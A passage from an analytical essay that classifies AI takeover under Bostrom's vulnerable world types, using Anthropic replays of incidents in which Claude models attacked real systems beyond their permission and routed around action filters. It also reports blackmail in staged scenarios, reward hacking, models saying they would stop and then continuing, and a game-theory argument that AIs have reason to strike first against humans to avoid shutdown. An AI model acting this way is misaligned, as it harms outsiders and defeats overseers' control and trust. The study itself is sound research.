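| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | It took the harmful step about as often as before, in roughly 45 per cent of replays |
| Mythos 5 | Added one unambiguous line stating that the host was on the public internet | It never took that step by the original route; in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
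| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | It engaged with the company in 67 per cent of replays, against 69 per cent before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner stating that access was not permitted | 23 per cent, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a firmer note prohibiting access | 0 per cent |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real | It backed off in 100 per cent of replays, against 5.5 per cent before |
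| Research model | Offered a way to end the task without penalty | It gave up in 100 per cent of replays within four turns of finding its target gone |

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so further proof made no difference. It had assumed it was allowed to attack because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the name matched. It mostly stopped when it saw signs that it had no permission.

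Mythos 5 changed its behaviour much less. At the step in the table's first row, it wrote that its target might be real in about 11 per cent of replays, rising to about 88 per cent when there were extra signs that the target was real. It went ahead about as often in both cases.

Instructions also became less effective within a few turns. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity gives it a kind of momentum. The figures would also fit a tendency to follow the most recent instruction. Neither explanation looks much like an actor weighing consequences, although people also find it hard to abandon something they have started.

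Most of these edits changed what the model knew about its situation, while the incentive test is about rewards, penalties and threats. The penalty-free exit comes closest to an experiment on incentives. The lower penalty for quitting seems to have made the research model quit, but the same edit also gave the model an explicit way to quit, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times during its incident, which suggests that a working exit alone might have been enough for that model.

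In a clearer example, Anthropic tested safeguards by replaying parts of the runs with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack when blocked, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar by another route. The workarounds were simple, and Anthropic thinks the filter would largely have stopped the model. Even so, Mythos 5 kept its goal and changed its method, as a terrorist does on a larger scale when they find one city guarded and pick another.

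### Who supplied the goal

People gave the models that goal by telling them to capture a flag. This is the biggest difference from the running case, where nobody gave the agent its goal. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents, and it found no attempt to conceal evidence.

But nobody told the models to be reckless. Someone can assign a model a goal without deciding how much harm it should accept along the way, just as a client can hire a builder to clear a site without telling him to knock down the neighbour's wall. The motive test is partly about how much harm an actor will accept, so in that limited sense the incidents are evidence about the models themselves.

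Anthropic didn't find a single cause for this disregard. It suspects that one contributor was reward hacking, in which models learn during training to collect rewards through shortcuts their designers didn't intend. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the platform, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in settings that encouraged reward hacking attacked it in 38 per cent of runs. This suggests that reward hacking learned on one kind of task can lead a model to harm outsiders on another, though it doesn't show that the model had any goal beyond succeeding at its task.

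Earlier evidence about motives came from staged scenarios. The best-known example is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), quoted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). In it, Lynch and colleagues gave AI models considerable autonomy and obstructed the models' goals. Models from every major provider they tested sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour such as blackmail and corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios to actions that could lead to death. The researchers attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. They knew of no such case in real use at the time.

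Descriptions like "deliberate" are open to the objection that they assume what the motive test is supposed to establish. A model that writes a blackmail letter might have a goal that it values more than the victim's interests. It might also be continuing a story in which blackmail is the obvious next event. One way to tell these apart is to check whether the apparent preference survives a change of wording or setting, and Anthropic's follow-up questions to the models in the incidents show how unstable the answers can be:

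- Asked whether it had authorization to attack the real company, Opus 4.7 said yes 75 per cent of the time. Asked who had granted it, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.
- Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers, but in 27 per cent when the question described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read.
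- The research model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed if it knew its target was real. In 210 of those 225 it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

This inconsistency makes the models' statements a poor guide to what they would sacrifice for a goal. It doesn't prove that the models have no motives, since people's answers also change with the wording of a question. The models' behavior is better evidence, but only if one knows how they interpreted their situation.

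### When a model suspects a test

Almost all of this evidence comes from tests, and a model that suspects it is being tested may act differently. It might behave well because it expects evaluators to be watching, or badly because it thinks nothing around it is real.

Anthropic ran into the second problem when it rebuilt the security exercise as an actual simulation, with 150 runs. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed set-up would produce, because the automated auditor running the exercise tried to draw out bad behaviour. More importantly, the model treated something as fake in every harmful run. In about three quarters of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were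 real but took the people for bots or actors. Since the environment was in fact simulated, these runs don't show what the models would do to people they believed were real.

Better behaviour is just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. If awareness is responsible, the newer models' lower rates of misbehaviour may be a poor guide to what they would do in ordinary use.

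Real incidents only partly solve this problem. Mythos 5 was on the real internet, but in its reasoning it mostly described its environment as a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, which may make a model more likely to conclude it is in one when it is unsure. Opus 4.7's incident is easier to interpret because the model plainly described the company's users as real in its reasoning. But it also believed it had permission, so this isn't a case of a model knowingly attacking an innocent outsider either.

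### How long agents can keep going

The agent in the running case has to keep working towards its goal through many setbacks. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run and spent most of them trying to get the package published. But a single run can't show how well agents generally handle long tasks. METR measures this more systematically with what it calls a time horizon.

To measure a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long each task takes a person. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. On METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable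 Tasks* (2026). An update in November 2026 added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents the update, concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that time horizons measure how difficult a task is for people, not how long an AI can act on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent under different assumptions. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either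 direction if the estimates of human times were systematically wrong. METR gives OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. With an error of up to that size, the true figure could be anywhere between about one and five hours.

Agents do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who co-wrote the normal-technology argument, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Taking over would presumably involve a lot of open-ended work, including dealing with people who might resist, so a long time horizon in software doesn't measure how close the running case is.

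None of the three tests requires competence, but competence affects how much of what an agent achieves can be explained by its own choices. If a person has to rescue the agent every few minutes, that person's decisions explain most of the result. In the Claude incidents, nobody stepped in for many hours, and the agents chose most of the intermediate steps.

### A verdict on each test

- The choice test: met, for these incidents. The people who left the connection open are in the same position as the banks and cloud companies in the running case. They made the break-ins possible, but an account that mentioned only their mistakes would leave out why Mythos 5 published the package when other models at the same point held back.
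- The incentive test: partly met. The models changed course when they learned that they lacked permission, and Mythos 5 looked for ways round obstacles. But Anthropic's experiments barely touched rewards and threats, and some of the responses they did find faded within a few turns. Whether a model would trade one outcome against another in a stable way is still unclear.
- The motive test: unknown. The models pursued goals that people had set, and how much harm they would accept for those goals varied with what they took to be real or permitted. Clear evidence would be a model that knowingly harmed real people, without believing it had permission, for an end that nobody had given it. None of the four Claude incidents is a case of that.

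## Classifying the case with the AI as a technology people release

The people who launch an AI agent are actors, whether or not the agent is one. One way to classify the running case is to treat the agent as an object, like a bomb or a particle accelerator, and look only at its developers. The type of vulnerability then depends on what they knew about the danger and why they went ahead.

### Hidden risks and rivals

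Type-0 is the first type to consider, because nobody in the running case wanted anyone to die. It requires a hidden risk that leads to devastation by default. Bostrom also requires the cause to be "bad luck, not coordination failure", so the case fits only if the developers would have been willing to go ahead even if they had coordinated with everyone else.

Bostrom's note calling Type-0 a limiting case of Type-1 adds a standard of care. The people involved are "normally responsible", and they proceed after giving the technology "an ordinary amount of scrutiny". The company in the running case might meet that standard because it tested its agent and found nothing wrong, but a company that skipped the tests would not.

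Bostrom applies these conditions to a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo", in which a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere. Scientists overlook this as easily as they overlooked the second lithium isotope before the Castle Bravo test, and the first nuclear test, in 1945, ends human history.

Bostrom considers this an imperfect example of a pure accident. Suppose careful calculations had put the chance of ignition at 1 per cent, and it would have taken another ten years to settle the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany was building a bomb, and that Hitler might not stop for a 1 per cent risk. They might have gone ahead with the test to make a Nazi nuclear monopoly less likely. Nobody in this version wants the destruction either, but Bostrom thinks it fits as a Type-2a vulnerability, in which the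 harm is a risk that a few actors impose on everyone else.

In the second version, unlike the first, people know about the risk and have a rival. Bostrom changes both together, which leaves open how to classify a case where only one changes. If there is a rival but nobody knows about the risk, the case stays in Type-0, provided the same people would have gone ahead without the rival. If people know about the risk but have no rival, the classification is much less clear.

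The rival may also be less reckless than people fear. Bostrom cites an account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, which suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, and that this may have made Hitler less enthusiastic about the bomb. If so, fear of Germany might have led the Americans to take a risk that was helping to hold Germany back. The American scientists also kept working after Germany's defeat had removed their original reason for hurrying.

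### Where Bostrom puts AI

In a note to the Castle Bravissimo passage, Bostrom presents a race to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a real-world version of the same Type-2a problem. He had earlier helped to model such races formally. Nielsen makes a similar point about a wider group, arguing that everyone who can take part in building superintelligence has an incentive to do so, even if the collective risk is enormous.

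Elsewhere in the 2019 paper, AI is something that people use. Bostrom lists it among the technologies that might one day produce a "safe first strike", alongside biological weapons and swarms of killer drones. He also includes it among several advances that threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, and he imagines an AI police force that lets a ruler kill much of the population without fear of revolt. AI is also part of his remedy, a surveillance scheme that would use software to monitor everyone. In *How civilization could destroy itself*, a 2019 TED interview, Bostrom adds artificial general intelligence to a list of technologies that might make mass destruction easy, which is the Type-1 danger. So he has put AI in both Type-1 and Type-2a, and in both types people make the dangerous decision.

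### Three launches

The following three versions of the launch test the borders between the types. In each of them the agent takes over.

| Version | Risk that people estimate | True risk | Why the developer launches | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 0.01 per cent | 50 per cent | The benefits seem far larger than the risk | Type-0 |
| Race | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | A rival would launch at 20 per cent | Type-2a |
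| Knowing gamble | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | A coordinated world thinks the benefits are worth it | Neither, cleanly |

Here, a true risk of 50 per cent means that half of all agents made this way would have a dangerous goal and the ability to take over.

In the honest mistake, a coordinated world would almost certainly have gone ahead too. A 0.01 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800,000 deaths on average. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, so the estimated risk equals less than five days of ordinary deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses the daily figure to argue that doing without advanced AI is dangerous too, and people could reasonably hope that advanced AI would save far more than 800,000 lives. But the true chance of takeover is 50 per cent, 5,000 times their estimate. Devastation is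 also the default outcome if developers keep launching, because the chance of at least one takeover reaches about 97 per cent after five independent launches. The case therefore meets every condition for Type-0.

The Type-0 classification depends on everyone making the same mistake. Suppose instead that ten developers each study the agent honestly, and that each has an independent one-in-five chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If any of them can launch alone, the chance that at least one does so is about 89 per cent. Bostrom calls this general problem the unilateralist's curse. On average, eight of the ten would have objected to the launch, so the disaster is a coordination failure rather than a Type-0 case, even though nobody was greedy or afraid of a rival.

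### The race

In the race, the developer knows the risk. If its rival is certain to launch, holding back raises the risk to the world from 10 to 20 per cent. If the rival might not launch, going first lowers the risk only when the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to launch, because a 50 per cent chance of a 20 per cent risk is a 10 per cent risk overall. A developer that cared only about human survival could therefore justify launching. Both developers might have preferred to wait for a safer system if each could have relied on the other to wait, so the launch is a coordination failure and the case is Type-2a.

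This calculation assumes that the first launch prevents the second. If the rival launches anyway, the chance that at least one agent takes over is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent, and going first has made things worse. A developer could easily persuade itself that the rival won't launch, particularly if the developer stands to make a lot of money.

The vulnerable world hypothesis requires devastation to be "extremely likely", and a 10 per cent risk falls short of that. The definition of Type-2a has no such requirement, and Bostrom applies it to a risk of only 1 per cent. If every launch carries an independent 10 per cent risk, the total risk passes 90 per cent only at the 22nd launch. So a race of this kind would support the hypothesis if it went on through many dangerous launches, but not if the first success ended it.

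### The knowing gamble

In the last version, a single international body controls the launch. It knows that the risk of disaster is 10 per cent and accepts it for the benefits, and the disaster happens.

A coordinated world might well accept such a risk. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes up the question of whether it would be wildly irresponsible to expose humanity to even a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation. He argues that launching superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. After a successful launch, death rates fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which raises the average to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives people a longer expected life than never launching when

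(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33 per cent. At a 10 per cent risk, success would need to add about four and a half years.

A coordinated world can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's next model weighs that gain against the deaths that occur in the meantime, which he sets at about one person in 40 each year. The best time to wait, in years, is

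t = (1/r) × ln(p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

where p is the risk today, r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cover starting risks of 5 and 20 per cent but not 10. Putting 10 per cent into the formula shows that waiting is worthwhile only if safety work cuts the risk by more than about a fifth each year. If safety work halves the risk each year, the best wait is about 19 months, and the risk at launch is then about 3.4 per cent.

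These figures count only the interests of people alive now. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and warns that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier attempt at the same problem, concludes that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Taking a 10 per cent risk might therefore be good for the people who decide to take it but bad for humanity over the long run. A coordinated world might also never launch. Bostrom worries that an international body with broad discretion could decide "not today" each time the launch date arrived.

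If the world takes the gamble and loses, the case fits neither Type-0 nor Type-2a cleanly. It isn't Type-0, because the risk wasn't hidden and devastation wasn't the default outcome, since nine launches in ten would have gone well. Bostrom also requires that the costs turn out larger than expected, by which he seems to mean that people misjudged the odds. Here the costs arguably were larger than expected, but only because the world lost a sensible bet. The case isn't Type-2a either, because although the international body had an incentive to launch, coordination didn't fail, and a world with such a body has at least partly left the semi-anarchic default condition.

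Type-0 is the closer fit of the two. Its definition is the only one of the four that doesn't include the semi-anarchic default condition, so it covers disasters that better coordination wouldn't prevent.

The knowing gamble also makes the race harder to classify. A race is a coordination failure only if coordinated developers would have waited. By Bostrom's formula, they would wait if safety work were cutting a 10 per cent risk by more than a fifth each year. If it were slower, they would launch at once, so the rival makes no difference to the decision and the race is a knowing gamble. If safety work halves the risk each year, rivalry accounts for the difference between a 10 per cent risk and a 3.4 per cent risk, or about two thirds of the danger. The same launch, with the same risk and the same rival, can therefore be a coordination failure or a knowing gamble, depending on how fast safety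 research is going.

### Whether the risk is still hidden

Releasing the AI is hard to explain as an honest mistake after years of public argument about AI takeover. Bostrom discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which urges governments to ban advanced AI worldwide. Developers have heard such warnings too, and Nielsen thinks that early ones inspired several "very power-oriented people" to start today's leading AI companies.

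But the risks in Bostrom's own examples weren't secret either. Physicists had examined atmospheric ignition and strangelets and thought the chance of either was negligible. If one had turned out to be a real danger, they would have been wrong only about the size of the risk. So in a Type-0 case, the size of the risk has to be hidden, but its existence can be common knowledge. A company can still be in such a case if it takes the warnings seriously, investigates them, and arrives at an estimate thousands of times too low.

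A company that dismisses the warnings is different, because a technology that might kill billions would ordinarily get more scrutiny than that. Type-2a may then be the better description, even if the company has no rival. In another note, Bostrom describes it as a coordination problem when someone gains profit or prestige by imposing a risk on the whole world. He finds traces of this even in the strangelet scenario, since countries fund particle physics partly for prestige, and the officials who allocate the money may value scientific curiosity more than the public does. By that standard, pure Type-0 cases must be rare, and a very profitable AI system is unlikely to be one.

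A danger is harder to classify when people expect it in general but can't describe it in detail. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the term "state of vulnerability" for a world in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control, and only a catalyst is missing, which could be misalignment or a malfunction. It argues that only a small minority of pathways would stay safe for as long as the system was in service.

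Insurers can price fire cover for a thousand houses without knowing which ones will burn or how. Similarly, a company that knows one in ten of its agents will turn out to have a dangerous goal knows about the risk, even if it can't detect the goal. The running case is therefore not Type-0 merely because the company's tests missed the goal.

Ignorance of the mechanism does matter when it makes people badly underestimate the total risk. The yield of Castle Bravo fell far outside the predicted range because the range covered only the uncertainties the scientists had thought of. AI developers could make the same kind of mistake if they measured how often their tests miss a familiar kind of misbehaviour, then released an agent that misbehaves in a way no test covers. That would be a Type-0 case, even though everyone had known in general terms that AI could be dangerous.

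For AI companies today, Type-2a seems the better fit, because the warnings are well known and competition is intense. Bostrom observes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. He thinks a developer with a clear lead could use some of it to take extra precautions. He finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, partly because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But a few months doesn't leave much time for precautions.

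### Deliberate release and mass use

The running case assumes that nobody wanted the takeover. If someone instead releases the agent to cause mass destruction, that person belongs to the apocalyptic residual, and the case is Type-1 as long as such releases are easy enough to be almost inevitable.

That depends mostly on how many people have access. If only a company's 5,000 employees can use the agent, and they are typical of the population, Bostrom's rate of one person in a million implies a chance of about 0.5 per cent that any of them belongs to the residual. Screening the staff could lower that chance further. If 100 million people can download the agent, about a hundred of them belong to the residual, and a single release might be enough.

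Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, considers deliberate malice the most important problem in AI safety. He sorts dangerous systems by cause (on purpose, by mistake, through their environment or independently) and by timing (before or after deployment). He argues that malicious design is the hardest to defend against because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of flaw. But someone could release a dangerous AI on purpose without wanting destruction. Yampolskiy also imagines activists who help a confined AI escape because they believe all intelligent beings should be free. These activists are more like the over-optimistic developer among the ten than the apocalyptic residual.

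Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it confers raw power and lowers the barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not a "rogue" system gets out of control. That is a good reason to take Type-1 seriously when thinking about AI in general, but it doesn't help classify a takeover that nobody wanted.

Type-2b could apply if each user of AI agents added a tiny amount of risk. If a million firms each ran an agent with an independent one-in-a-million chance of taking over, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 63 per cent. But firms mostly run copies of a few models, and if one copy has a dangerous goal, the others probably have it too. The risk then depends on the developer's decision to release the model, so the relevant types are again Type-0 and Type-2a.

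### After the launch

Studying only the developers can explain why a company releases a dangerous agent. For a technology like the atomic bomb or a particle accelerator, that covers nearly all the human decisions that matter. If a bomb ignited the atmosphere, for example, the reaction would spread without any further human action, and nobody would have time to respond.

In the running case, much of the outcome depends on what the agent does after launch. Two companies could launch agents for the same reasons and with the same estimate of the risk. If one agent lets people switch it off and the other resists, the results could differ by billions of lives, and the companies' motives would not explain the difference.

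*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) separates these two parts. It treats competitive deployment as one pathway to disaster, and uses five properties of an AI system (capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and strategic competence) to describe how the system might become an "independent or semi-independent causal actor". In the three launches above, a single percentage represents all five. To decide whether that percentage should be 10 or 50, a developer would have to ask what the agent would try to do once free, and how it would respond when people tried to stop it.

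## Classifying the case with the AI as one of the actors

If the AI in the running case is an actor, its reasons for acting help determine the type of vulnerability. Type-0 no longer fits well, because the agent causes the devastation on purpose, or at least accepts it as a side effect of reaching its goal. That leaves the types that depend on who acts and why.

### Whether the AI belongs to the apocalyptic residual

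Bostrom's case for Type-1 rests on the law of large numbers, the statistical rule that the share of a large population with some trait will be close to the chance that any one person has it. If each person has even a tiny chance of wanting to blow up a city, a population of billions will almost certainly include some who do. Bostrom thinks this holds for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, and especially once everybody has heard of it, as they would after the first attack.

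The agent in the running case acts because it expects to gain from a takeover, which brings it money, computers and freedom from interference. Members of the residual would act even if it harmed them badly, and Bostrom says that only someone with "quite unusual values" would blow up a city under those conditions. The agent would have left civilization alone if destroying it would have ruined the agent's chances of reaching its goal.

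This doesn't quite settle the matter, because Bostrom's wording describes what members of the residual would do even if they suffered badly for it, which they may not. His list of motives includes extortion, and an extortionist hopes to profit. Even on the strictest reading, some misaligned AIs would qualify, such as one that wanted human extinction and didn't mind being destroyed too.

A better reason to keep the running case out of Type-1 is that Type-1 disasters happen when a few actors want to cause destruction and have a weapon that is easy to get and use. In the running case, taking over the world is hard, and the motive for it may be common among the AI systems that could do it.

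Threats might fail to deter the AI, as they fail to deter the residual, but for a different reason. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that a misaligned AI already expects people to switch it off or retrain it if they can, so threatening to do so if it misbehaves gives it no further reason to behave. A terrorist, by contrast, does have something to lose by going to prison, but cares more about something else. The AI might still respond to an offer, even if threats don't deter it.

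### How copying changes the odds

Bostrom's argument works for people because they make decisions fairly independently. One person's decision to bomb a city is little evidence about what the neighbours will do. AI agents can be exact copies of one another, so a million copies of one model are closer to a single draw from a population than to a million draws.

The table compares three populations of a million agents. Every agent has a one-in-a-million chance of turning destructive, but the populations differ in how many agents turn together. The last column uses 300 to represent the several hundred bombers that "easy nukes" might require.

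| Population | Chance that at least one turns | How many turn, if any do | Chance that 300 or more turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million independent agents | 63 per cent | Usually one or two | Practically zero |
| 1,000 different models, each with 1,000 identical copies | 0.1 per cent | Usually 1,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| A million identical copies of one model | 0.0001 per cent | All million | 0.0001 per cent |

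The 63 per cent is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000. The average number of agents that turn is exactly one in all three populations, so it doesn't show how they differ. If a single agent can devastate civilization, copying makes the world much safer, because there are fewer independent chances for an agent to turn. If it takes several hundred agents, the independent population is the safest and the mixed population is the most dangerous. A million identical copies are very unlikely to turn, but if they did, police who could have coped with one or two attackers would face a million at once.

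Among people, the one-in-a-million figure is a guess about how common a certain kind of person is. Applied to a newly trained model, it is the probability that training gave the model a destructive goal, and it is hard to see what would justify a number that low. A developer who puts that probability at 1 per cent should expect either none of the model's copies to turn destructive or all of them, because they share the same training.

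The law of large numbers can still apply to training runs. If every new model has an independent 1 per cent chance of having a destructive goal, the chance that at least one of 300 models has such a goal is about 95 per cent. The running case relies on this kind of assumption, since it supposes that such an agent will eventually appear. But even different models may not be independent, because companies use similar methods and could all make the same mistake.

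Identical copies also don't always act identically, since they get different tasks and their outputs are partly random. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on realistic computing tasks in which a shortcut would usually help but was often against the rules. One shortcut was to take cloud-computing credits from another team without approval. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none in 168 runs each.

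Shortcut-taking clusters by model, as we would expect if copies share dispositions. But even the model with the highest rate, Gemini 3 Flash, took shortcuts in only 17.3 per cent of its runs. A large population of copies with this kind of shared tendency would look more like Bostrom's human population, in which a few people do something that most don't. Copies would all misbehave together only if they shared a goal that led to the same choice in almost every situation.

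The agent in the running case has such a goal. Salib and Goldstein suggest that if copies have identical goals and can coordinate, they are best described as a single decision-maker. On that view, a million copies of the agent are one very powerful actor, which points towards Type-2a.

### Why very different goals might lead to a takeover

A Type-2a vulnerability needs an incentive that would move what Bostrom calls "a wide range of normally motivated actors". An AI with a goal nobody intended isn't normally motivated. However, instrumental convergence can take the place of normal motivation, because it means that AIs with very different goals have reasons to do the same things. They would have reasons to gather resources, avoid shutdown and stop people from changing their goals. An AI whose goal had been changed would no longer work towards the old one.

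Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

Thorstad accepts that things like money are useful for many goals, but argues that the other two claims don't follow. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that self-preservation supports predictions of catastrophic resistance to shutdown only with substantial extra assumptions.

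This is a good objection to treating instrumental convergence as a law of nature. But Thorstad's third claim is stronger than a Type-2a vulnerability requires. An AI that killed 15 per cent of people while gathering resources, and then lost to the survivors, would have devastated civilization without permanently disempowering humanity.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which relies on counting the options open to an agent. As a simplified example, suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of four states. It is off in one of them and can reach the other three only by staying on. If the agent is equally likely to have any ranking of the four states, it has a three in four chance of ranking one of the other states above "off", which gives it a reason to avoid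 shutdown. If it could reach 99 states by staying on, that chance would be 99 in 100.

Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where an agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. Dreamland has the most options, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to go there. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, in which case counting states was a poor guide. He also objects that the theorem describes what most rearrangements of an agent's values would favour, whereas an actual agent acts on the values it got from training, which doesn't pick them at random.

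Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence. He treats power as having a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, to choose from. He proves that several versions of this are useful to most agents with randomly chosen goals, but also that no such measure can rank every pair of options. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of power, which is easy to follow with ten possible outcomes:

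- The power to rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely.
- The power to raise one outcome's probability to 25 per cent, leaving the other nine equally likely.

An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes should take the first, which guarantees it a good result, while the second gives it about a 92 per cent chance of one. An agent that wants just one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 25 per cent chance instead of 11 per cent. Without knowing anything about the agent's goal, nobody can say which it is more likely to choose.

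The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind would rank anything above it. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than to that of agents with many rivals. He adds that one agent's power doesn't always come at the expense of another's. If a group of friends will each go along with anyone's choice of pizza toppings, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. People and a misaligned AI are unlikely to be so accommodating, but the example shows that an AI's interest in power doesn't automatically give it a reason to take power from people.

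Tarsney's result is most informative in cases like the running one, where the agent can realistically hope to take over. Thorstad's bank robbery objection still applies, because an AI could want power but care too much about people to take it. He thinks that language models' grasp of morality makes extreme misalignment less likely, and reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. That refusal is weak evidence, because in Anthropic's follow-up tests on the security incidents, a model usually said it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on anyway.

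Experiments don't yet show a simple trend. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested a small language model at 16 stages of its training on the same 76 tasks, which covered things like evading shutdown and running copies of itself. The share of answers that showed power-seeking or similar reasoning was 25.0 per cent at the first stage, reached 46.1 per cent early in reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. More training to get right answers therefore didn't steadily increase this kind of reasoning. But another AI model graded the answers, and a second grader agreed with it only 69 per cent of the time on average. The study also measured only what the model wrote, which may not match how it would act.

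### A reason to strike first

Salib and Goldstein argue that present law would give an AI that wants power a strong reason not to pursue it peacefully, even if it might otherwise prefer to. AI systems are property, so a company may switch off or retrain one that doesn't serve the company's purposes, with the support of courts and police. The AI has a reason to prevent this, and everyone who might help the company becomes a threat to the AI.

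The model is a game with two players, humans and AIs. To "attack" means to try to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. For humans, this includes switching the AI off, retraining it or keeping it under total control. To "ignore" means to pursue one's own goals. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
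| Humans ignore | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs ignore them, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for humans whatever the AIs do, and the same is true for the AIs. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if they ignored each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off.

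The numbers follow from a few assumptions. A successful attacker gets resources that the loser would have used, but attacks destroy some of what both sides want. It is better to attack than to be attacked, and a war between two attackers destroys more than a one-sided attack. Salib and Goldstein apply the model to AIs of very roughly human ability, because people can switch off much weaker systems and much stronger ones might have nothing to fear from people.

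The matrix resembles "safe first strike", but the motive is slightly different. In Bostrom's main version, a state strikes first mainly out of fear, so it would have little reason to do so if it were sure its rival would never strike. In the matrix, each side gains by attacking even when it is sure the other is peaceful. That is closer to a variant Bostrom also considers, in which a nuclear assault brings great economic gains as well as safety.

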